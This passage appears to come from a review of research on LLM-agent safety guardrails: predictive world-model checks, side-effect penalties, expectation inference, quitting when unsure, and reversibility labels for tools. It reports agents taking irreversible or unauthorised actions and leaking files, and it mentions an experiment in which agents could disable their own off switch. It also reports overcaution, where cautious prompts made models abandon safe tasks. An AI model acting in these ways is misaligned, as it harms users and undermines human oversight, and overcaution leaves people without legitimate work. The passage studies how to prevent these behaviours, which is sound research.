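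An agent guarded by SafePred also takes about three times as long per task as an unguarded one. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small neural network that needs about 25 milliseconds per check. It keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action will change that summary. From the prediction it estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over the run. Risk can build up through steps that each look routine, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later leaks it by creating a public link.

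On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms in 3.7% of the safe runs. The false alarm rate matters because a guardrail that stopped every run at the first step would catch every hazard. On another benchmark, ASSE-Security, a version of DreamGuard without the recurrent world model flagged all the unsafe runs but also 73.7% of the safe ones. The full version flagged 77.2% of the unsafe runs and 9.8% of the safe ones.

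DreamGuard was trained on other runs from SafetyDrift, so it may partly be recognising patterns from its training. On ASSE-Security, which it was not trained on, it stepped in before the first hazard in only 34.8% of the unsafe runs. But that benchmark mainly contains immediate hazards, which leave less time for a warning.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones. Flagging runs at random would have done slightly better. Lin and colleagues developed a competing system, and their test used a different kind of task from the ones SafePred was built for. The test suggests that SafePred's own results may not carry over to other settings, though it doesn't refute them.

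*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a guardrail that predicts the state a tool call will produce and withholds tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state. For example, it would not offer the tool that disables the firewall to an agent that has gained administrator access. *JANUS* (2026), another guardrail, trains a model on simulated runs to spot current risks and to predict later unsafe outcomes from the first part of a run.

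### More accurate forecasts, slightly better plans

If inaccurate forecasts hold agents back, better forecasts should improve their results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* with WorldEvolver, a system that improves a language model's forecasts during use without retraining the model.

WorldEvolver stores the outcome of each action and retrieves the most similar cases when the agent considers a new action. When a forecast is wrong, a language model writes a general rule to prevent the same error. The agent proposes an action, reads the forecast for it, and then chooses what to do. WorldEvolver hides the forecast if the world model has low confidence in it.

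The forecasts improved greatly, but success at the tasks changed much less. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the share of observations that the Gemma-4-26B model predicted exactly rose from 3.6% to 52.9%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, it rose from 0.4% to 51.6%. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of five attempts, for two styles of agent, ReAct and ReflAct.

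| Game and agent style | Gemma-4-26B: no forecasts | Gemma-4-26B: WorldEvolver | GPT-5.4-mini: no forecasts | GPT-5.4-mini: WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 23.9% | 26.1% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct | 26.1% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct | 44.4% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 42.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The four rows cover 448 tasks, counting each task once per style. Gemma solved 145 of them without forecasts and 164 with WorldEvolver. GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger model, solved 246 without forecasts and 245 with WorldEvolver. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could already work out most of what the forecasts contained.

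A second comparison shows even more clearly that less accurate predictions need not make an agent much less successful. When the researchers cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each run, the share of exactly correct predictions in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. When they cleared it before each task in the planning test, the success rate fell by only about one percentage point. The drops aren't directly comparable, because the agent in the planning test kept its memory across the five attempts at a task. But a wrong forecast also does little damage in these games, because it matters only if it changes the agent's action, and even then the agent can often recover. These results may therefore understate the value of accurate forecasts where harm is irreversible, such as when someone inhales poison.

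### When the agent decides whether to look

WorldEvolver gives the agent its forecasts, whereas *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let the agent choose whether to get one. The study tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. At each turn, an agent could act or first simulate an action. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were right.

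Most of the agents did worse with it. Average success rose slightly for two models, stayed the same for one and fell for six. GPT-5 improved from 47% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick fell from 35% to 27%. Agents did even worse when the researchers required them to simulate before acting.

The agents varied widely in how often they used the simulator. GPT-5 used it in 21% of the tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7% and Llama-4-Maverick in almost all of them. On a separate set of questions about pictures, where a video generator served as the simulator, six of the nine models used it in about 1% of cases or fewer, and GPT-5 never used it.

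Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the reasons agents succeeded or failed. When they failed, agents misread the simulated results, kept replanning without making progress, or repeated the same actions. Many also simulated only the plan they already favoured, which can reinforce a mistaken idea. Agents that called the simulator more often tended to do worse, although this could be because they called it more on difficult tasks.

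The experiment's rules may explain part of the decline. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulation uses one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulated a lot had fewer turns left for real actions. This would penalise Llama-4-Maverick more than GPT-5. GPT-5 also crossed the frozen lake more often when it could simulate, 89% of the time instead of 77%. One would hope simulation helps in a game where a wrong step can end the run, but this gain comes from one model, and the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45% in the same game.

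### Advice and vetoes

A guardrail can solve the problem of agents not consulting forecasts by checking every action itself. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three settings. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, forecasts were advisory, so the agent could request one and ignore it. In the third, the same forecasts were binding, and a guardrail checked proposed actions and sent back any it flagged as too risky so that the agent could revise them.

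They tested four models in two environments: digital workflows with rules about which tools and information an agent may use, and simulated household tasks. By default, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster. All figures below are out of 100. "Safe success" is the percentage of household runs in which the agent demonstrably completed the task safely.

| Model | Forecasts | Workflows: safety adherence | Workflows: task completion | Household: safe success |
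|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 |
| | Advisory | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2 |
| | Binding | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4 |
| | Advisory | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0 |
| | Binding | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3 |
| | Advisory | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9 |
| | Binding | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
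| | Advisory | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0 |
| | Binding | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0 |

Binding forecasts made all four models safer in the workflows, though GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Only Gemini-3.7-Flash safely completed more of the household tasks with binding forecasts. Models with binding forecasts used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as models without forecasts in the workflows, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

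Small differences in the household column mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success fell by 5.5 points when it had access to an advisory forecasting tool, but it never called the tool in those tasks, so the drop must come from chance or from the tool's mere availability. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 12.6 points is large enough to take more seriously.

Advice helped little even when agents asked for it. In the workflows, agents asked for it in 25–47% of runs, and they proposed a different action after 88–95% of the forecasts. But by the researchers' measure, the advice turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of cases. Agents sometimes treated a reassuring forecast as permission. One agent asked about a compliance report it was about to file, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The benchmark's evaluator judged that the agent had broken an access rule.

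Even a forecast that can block an action may fail to prevent harm. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the world model identified the danger from the live strip but scored the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the agent pour. If such scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.7 would also allow spraying in the storeroom, where the risk is 20%. A sensible threshold has to depend on how bad the harm would be.

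### Missed risks and corrupted forecasts

Zhao and colleagues also checked the forecasts against recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the next action, or one several steps later, would break a safety rule. Overall accuracy often looked good because most actions were safe. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but misses every risky action.

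Recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster catches, is therefore more informative. For several models it dropped sharply beyond the first action, even where overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, though some models recovered at later steps. The test may also be harder than a guardrail's job. Predicting that the third action will leak private data requires predicting that the agent will choose to publish something two steps from now. A guardrail mainly has to predict what the present action makes possible or irreversible.

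To test whether agents used the content of the forecasts, the researchers corrupted that content in the workflows. In one version, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text and removed the risk score and advice. Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM-5.3-Flash also became safer and completed less. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both measures, so it seems to have relied on the explanations.

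This result counts against forecasts less than it seems to, because the corrupted version kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, which the guardrail needs to decide what to block. The result shows that two of the agents could behave safely without a meaningful explanation, as long as the guardrail still blocked the right actions.

In one of two further tests, the researchers reversed the guardrail's judgement, so that it treated safe actions as risky and risky ones as safe. In the other, they replaced the forecast with the result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. Each cell in the table gives safety adherence first and task completion second.

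| Basis for the guardrail's decision | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Trial in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With reversed forecasts, the agents completed almost no tasks and earned their best safety scores. An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing, so a safety score without a completion score can't show whether a guardrail works.

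The trials give the clearest evidence in the study that accurate predictions help. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored ten points higher on safety adherence with trials than with normal forecasts, and it completed slightly more of its tasks. The other two models did not improve in safety, which suggests that errors in predicting the next step were not limiting their safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that a trial verifies only one action, and an agent can still break a rule later in the run.

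### Imagined outcomes as reminders

In many systems the same language model is both the agent and the forecaster, which raises the question of how an agent could learn anything from its own forecast. Chen and Chen studied this in ALFWorld, where they could calculate the best action exactly. They collected 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions, one of which could not be carried out. A model rated each action after reading a short note about it, and they changed only the notes. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model rated the best action highest.

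| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its simulations, shuffled among the actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| What would really happen | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The tests with shuffled and true notes show that the models followed the notes, but their own simulations contained nothing they could use. Llama predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would succeed. The two larger models usually predicted that such an action would fail, but mostly when they had already rated it last. Notes from a better-informed source did help, and Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read Qwen's simulations.

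Over whole games, however, self-simulation helped. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 games when it rated its own proposals without notes, 90.3% with its own simulations, and 88.8% with notes on what would really happen. Most of the imagined details were wrong. When Qwen followed a simulation that placed the object it was looking for in a new location, the object was there only 32% of the time. Without simulations, it found the object on 16% of first visits.

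Qwen solved 87.3% of the games with notes that made no prediction and only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place in question, or stated that it had never been there. These notes produced two-thirds of the gain from simulation. Chen and Chen conclude that when the agent has to choose, a simulation mainly restates what it already knows. The agent loses track of useful facts in a long history, and writing a forecast brings them back. Shuffling the simulations among the actions cut success to 76.1%, so each reminder has to concern the right action.

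The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one model. For Gemma, recalled observations added only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Self-simulation added 6 points, but Gemma still reached only 76.9%, slightly below the 77.6% it achieved by acting without rating alternatives. ALFWorld is also a small, predictable game, and the simulations looked only one step ahead.

Predicting consequences could still prevent harm by reminding agents of what they already know. The agents that booked a hot tub for a pregnant client often no longer had her record in view when they confirmed, and writing a forecast just before the final click might have reminded them of it. But a forecast can't supply a causal link that the agent never knew. If the storeroom agent doesn't know about the duct, it will predict only that spraying will kill the insects.

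### Telling foresight from caution

A guardrail can reduce harm simply by making an agent more cautious. Suppose half the storerooms have an open duct and half have a sealed one. With the values from the original example, three agents would score as follows.

| Agent | Open duct | Sealed duct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sprays | −11 | 9 | −1 |
| Always sets traps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Predicts correctly and chooses accordingly | 5 | 9 | 7 |

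The cautious agent gains six of the eight points possible with perfect foresight, and it poisons nobody. A benchmark with only open ducts could not distinguish the cautious agent from the agent with foresight.

By this standard, the safety prompt on SafePred's long-term tasks produced caution, since the agent followed every policy but finished one task in 44. The reversed forecasts produced more extreme caution. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain from binding forecasts probably came partly from caution, because the model completed 8 points less of its work. SafePred's main results and Qwen3.5-27B's gain from binding forecasts go beyond caution, but they mostly concern rules that an action breaks immediately, and a reactive check could in principle catch such violations.

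DreamGuard's results on SafetyDrift are the best evidence that a system can identify in advance which runs will go wrong. But DreamGuard could have learned what the early steps of a bad run look like, so the results don't establish that it predicts consequences. Gemini-3.7-Flash's improvement with real trials is better evidence that information about an action's consequences leads to a safer choice, although it only covers looking one action ahead.

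An experiment to separate foresight from caution would need pairs of tasks that look the same to the agent when it chooses but have different later consequences, like the two storerooms. The forecaster would have access to the fact that distinguishes them, such as the building plan. Each agent would do both tasks under four conditions:

- no forecast
- the correct forecast
- the forecast that belongs to the other task in the pair
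- a warning with no information about consequences, issued as often as the forecasts warn of harm

If the agent has foresight, the correct forecast should lead it to set traps where the duct is open and spray where it is sealed. The swapped forecast should reverse those choices. An agent that is only cautious would set traps more often in both rooms, and the uninformative warning would work about as well as the forecast. Chen and Chen have used swapped notes this way, and the spa benchmark included a harmless version of every task. Neither experiment tested forecasts of delayed harm.

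Researchers could then vary whether the harm appears one, five or twenty steps after the choice, and make some of the harm irreversible. They should also record whether each forecast was right and whether the agent read it before choosing. If forecasts helped at one step but not at twenty, researchers could use these records to tell whether the forecaster had missed the harm or the agent had ignored the warning.

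## Acting on a model known to be incomplete

An agent's forecasts can't reveal a danger that its world model can't represent, but the agent can suspect that the model lacks something before it knows what. It can then investigate before acting, avoid changes it can't undo, ask someone, or stop. People can also supply the missing knowledge in advance.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose the storeroom agent gives the sleeper full weight but thinks there is only a 10% chance of a duct. It rates spray at 7 and traps at 5, so it sprays. Suppose it can check the building plan first. If the plan shows a duct, it sets traps, worth 5. If not, it sprays, worth 9. On average it gets (0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 9) = 8.6. Checking the plan is therefore worth up to 8.6 − 7 = 1.6, which decision theorists call the value of information. The agent should check if doing so reduces its payoff by less than that.

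| Credence in the duct | Best rating without looking | Average after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 8.8 | 8.96 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 7 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 5 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Checking the plan is most valuable when the agent's credence that the duct exists is 20%, where it rates spray and traps equally. Below 20%, the value of checking is 16 times the credence. At a credence of zero, the agent expects to learn nothing, so it refuses to check even if doing so takes very little effort, whether or not the duct exists. An agent that gives the sleeper no weight also refuses, because it would spray whatever it found on the plan.

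The agent calculates these values from its own credence, which may be wrong. If 10% of such storerooms have a duct but the agent thinks 1% do, it turns down an inspection worth 1.6 that costs only 0.5. With a credence of 10%, it would inspect and escape the trap described earlier, in which it sprayed indefinitely because it could not learn about the duct by counting dead insects.

An agent that can't identify what its model is missing could still assign some probability to spraying harming someone in a way it hasn't thought of. If it assigns 10% to a harm as bad as the sleeper's, a perfect inspection is again worth 1.6. But it is hard to know where to look, since a building plan shows ducts but not a cracked wall. A check that would reveal only half of the possible dangers is worth half as much, 0.8. Asking the caretaker whether there is any reason not to spray may reveal more of them than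 any single document.

Gathering information can also do damage. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents on "trap reads", in which reading something prevents the agent, for the rest of the run, from making a change it will need to make. An agent should take such losses into account when deciding whether to look.

### Penalties for side effects

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to make agents cautious about changing their surroundings in general, so that nobody would have to list every possible harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

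r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b′)

Here s′ is the state that follows the action, b′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. If R(s; x) is 1 when the agent can get from s to x and 0 when it can't, then

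d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max{0, R(b; x) − R(s; x)}, where the sum runs over all N states x.

(A discounted version gives R a value between 0 and 1 that falls as the journey gets longer.)

Suppose the storeroom agent's model has four states, one for each combination of insects or no insects and a sleeper who is alive or dead. The agent can always let insects back in, so before spraying it can reach all four states. If the spray kills the sleeper, the agent can no longer reach the two states in which she is alive, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With a 20% chance of killing her, the expected penalty is 0.1. An agent that gives her no moral weight then rates spray at 9 − 0.1β, and sets traps if β is above 40. The penalty can therefore make up for the missing moral weight.

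The penalty can't make up for a causal gap in the model. If the model contains only the states "insects" and "no insects", the agent can still reach both after spraying, so the penalty is zero however large β is. The penalty is also zero if the model includes the sleeper but not the duct. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes this objection to the whole family of methods, which assume that the agent's description of the world is detailed enough to represent the change.

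*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the real task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|] / scale,

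where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the scale makes it independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If an action changes what the agent could achieve on two auxiliary goals from 10 and 10 to 7 and 12, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that stays able to pursue many somewhat unrelated goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one.

This penalty counts gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues showed why in a test where the agent could disable its own off switch. When effects were measured against doing nothing, agents penalised only for losses would disable the switch, while agents penalised for any change would not. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

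The choice of baseline causes trouble of its own, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | What the agent compares with | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes made by others. It took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work. It saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back. |
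| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | The agent misses delayed effects, unless it also simulates what would follow in both cases. |

With stepwise inaction and those simulations, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided every fault the researchers tested for. But doing nothing can cause harm. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The researchers also gave the agents a perfect model of the effects of doing nothing, which an agent with a causal gap lacks.

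Another objection is that these penalties protect the agent's own options. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) argues that an agent has to consider effects on others explicitly. For example, an agent that locks the sleeper's door and keeps the key can still reach every state it could before, but the sleeper can't get out.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since exact relative reachability is impractical beyond grid worlds. Recent work on AI oversight has returned to attainable utility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three weaknesses in the original method: it requires the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will cause violations.

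*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates language-model agents against what the user authorised instead of against a baseline. Its benchmark of 201 office-style tasks counts any unauthorised change as collateral damage, even if the agent completes the task. This avoids the sushi and vase problems, but the benchmark's designers have to decide in advance what each user has authorised.

### Learning about side effects from people

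Saisubramanian and colleagues trace many side effects to missing knowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for gulls that would not move. Avoiding obstacles was the right goal, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds. Engineers later added this information.

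*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) presents a method for learning such things after deployment. The agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects. It learns a penalty for particular actions in particular situations, from people's feedback or its own exploration, though it may never observe the harm itself. It then picks the plan with the lowest expected penalty among those whose task reward is within a fixed amount (the *slack*) of the best possible.

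On the task alone, spraying scores 9 and setting traps scores 5. Once someone has reported a poisoning, a storeroom agent with a slack of 4 sets traps. With a slack of 3 it keeps spraying, however severe the reported harm, because it may give up at most 3 points on the task and setting traps would lose 4. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

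The agent also has to recognise the situations the feedback was about. If it can't tell storerooms with ducts from those without, it learns a single average penalty for spraying and, with enough slack, sets traps in all of them. Tests showed that the method can reduce side effects, but Saisubramanian and colleagues found that different forms of feedback biased what the agent identified as a side effect. Feedback also takes people's time and can arrive late, or not at all if a sleeper who wakes up ill doesn't know why.

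People can instead change the agent's surroundings, an approach Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. If the storeroom's owner sealed the duct, the agent could spray safely without learning anything. The owner would have to know about the duct and be able to reach it.

### Inferring what the user took for granted

A user's instructions also contain clues about what the user expected the agent to do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose a reward function by imagining how the agent will respond to it. If they are wrong about the world or the agent, a reward that seems right to them can produce the wrong behaviour.

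In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has them the wrong way round. Any reward that makes the agent press the right switch looks wrong to the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that gives the intended result in both the user's model and the agent's. Looking for the user's "true" reward would then be pointless. (The example works because the rewards attach to pressing a switch. If the user could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would work in both models.)

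They therefore have the agent infer the user's expectations, meaning the states the user expects it to visit or avoid. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the task as the user understands it, with the reward the user gave.
2. Mark every state that no best plan visits as possibly forbidden, and every state that all best plans visit as a possible goal.
3. Look for a plan that, in the agent's own model, avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals.
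4. If there isn't one, ask the user about a state that causes a conflict, and try again.

Suppose the agent knows about the duct but the storeroom's owner doesn't. In the owner's model, the best plan is to spray, which makes nobody ill and puts no traps on the floor. A state with an ill sleeper and a state with traps on the floor are therefore both possibly forbidden. The agent can't clear the insects without risking one or the other, so it asks. The owner says that illness is unacceptable and traps are fine, so the agent sets traps. The owner didn't have to think of the sleeper when giving the task.

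The researchers tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. On average, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions per problem, depending on the kind and size of the grid, and took less than four minutes even on the slowest. An adapted version of an older method that infers the intended reward without asking questions violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations per problem. Another method treats every feature the agent is unsure about as locked and asks which ones it may change. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

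A program with the correct answers simulated the user. The algorithm also needs a full description of what the user believes, and Mechergui and Sreedharan assume it is available. Most importantly, the algorithm looks for conflicts in the agent's own model. It can correct an omission by the user, but if the duct is missing from the agent's model too, the algorithm finds no conflict and asks the user nothing.

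### Stopping when unsure

A simpler option is to let the agent give up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

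The researchers compared three prompts. The ordinary one did not mention quitting. Another told the agent that it could quit at any time. The most detailed one required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out bad consequences or did not know enough to judge them. That prompt also told the agent not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or it could safely find out more first.

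In the bitcoin case, the agent with the ordinary prompt sent the money to the first address. The agent with only permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. The agent with the detailed instructions stopped and asked which address to use.

On a scale from 0 to 3, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17. The models differed widely, as the table shows for five of them.

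| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, detailed instructions | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt | Helpfulness, detailed instructions | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

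The average drop in helpfulness is small partly because gains in some models offset losses in others. The six proprietary models lost 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its score. The six open-weight models gained 0.04, though most of them hardly ever quit. The study also has no harmless versions of its scenarios, so it can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon work it could have done safely.

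In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones, in which the user had supplied the missing information or permission. They compared a prompt that urged caution with automatic checks that run before each tool call. The checks verify that the required information is present, that the agent has confirmed the current state, and that the user has approved the particular action. If something is missing, the agent asks for it, makes one limited check, or hands over to a person.

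Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent held back, then the share of safe scenarios it completed.

| Model | No instructions | Cautious prompt | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

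With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. The quitting study could not detect this kind of loss of usefulness. The effect varied greatly between models, and GPT-5.4-mini became both safer and more useful. The automatic checks did better overall, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more safe tasks with them than with no instructions at all. Since the checks can only hold up actions, something else in the set-up, such as the wording of the prompts, must have contributed to that increase.

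Quitting is often the wrong response to a modest doubt. Suppose leaving the insects alone is worth 0 and a storeroom agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a duct. If it quits, it gives up the safe option of setting traps, which is worth 5. Even without traps, spraying has a higher expected value than quitting until the chance of a duct reaches 45%. The instruction to quit also will not stop an agent that has never thought of a duct, because that agent will believe it has ruled out bad consequences.

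### Writing down what tools do

Developers can also describe an agent's tools in advance, including which of their effects are irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) presented a system that blocks a tool call unless it can find a way to undo the call. Unlike a predictive guardrail, POLAR relies on descriptions written by hand.

Each tool that changes something has a description of whether another tool can reverse the change exactly, reverse it under certain conditions, or compensate for it at a loss. Otherwise the change counts as irreversible. POLAR checks these descriptions against the current state of the database and scores each step of the way back from 0 to 1. If a description's author is 95% confident in it and undoing the step loses 10% of its value, the step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR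 blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks. On airline tasks, average reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models, which had started between 0.28 and 0.37, but fell for the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, one of them by 0.24, probably because POLAR blocked legitimate requests for returns and exchanges. Across all three domains, performance improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain.

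Another result raises doubt about whether the descriptions caused the gains. A version of the system that kept only descriptions of exact reversals blocked nearly every change, because the airline tools have no exact reversals. This version raised one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so blocking changes may explain the improvement. In addition, the reward measures task success rather than harm prevented.

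POLAR blocks a call when it has no description of how to undo it. But it may approve the call if a misleading description gives a way to undo it and omits an irreversible effect. For example, someone who doesn't know about the duct could write that opening a window reverses spraying, and the agent would then be allowed to spray and poison the sleeper.

Such descriptions are also hard to get right. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and put unknown tools in the most cautious class. Many tools already carry simple labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, those labels implied a different class from the one they had assigned. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original ones. Some disagreements were about what counts as undoing.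 For example, restoring a file from a backup can erase a colleague's later edits, and people may have already read a public message by the time it is deleted.

An agent does not automatically use the knowledge in a database. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect: computing something, reading data, making a correctable change, or doing something irreversible, such as sending an email. They used these declarations to generate correct examples, in which the agent always asks before an irreversible action, and trained small models on those examples.

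On the office tools, training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 53% to 99%. Before training, it had taken 94 irreversible actions without asking in 498 tasks, and the first trained version took none. The models then received a set of online-shopping tools they had never seen.

| Model in 547 shopping tasks | Success rate | Irreversible actions without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
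| Trained on office tools | 83% | 24 |
| Trained with declared effects visible and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |

The trained model was more capable but asked less often before paying, cancelling or refunding. The declarations had shaped its training examples, but the model had never seen them, so it seems to have learned to ask before using tools with certain names. Showing it the declarations and varying the tool names helped only slightly, and the difference between 24 and 19 could be chance.

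Kovalenko and Redchych also trained models to decline requests when the necessary tool was missing. This went too far for the small model Falcon3-3B, which almost stopped using the shopping tools, falling from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01. It broke no safety rules, but its success rate halved to 17%.

### Which gap each method can repair

The table compares the methods for three storeroom agents. One has never considered a duct, one gives it a 10% chance, and one knows about it but gives the sleeper no weight.

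| Method | Never considered the duct | Thinks it 10% likely | Knows, but gives the sleeper no weight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing to inspect | No | Yes, if looking costs less than 1.6 | No | Time, and any damage done by looking |
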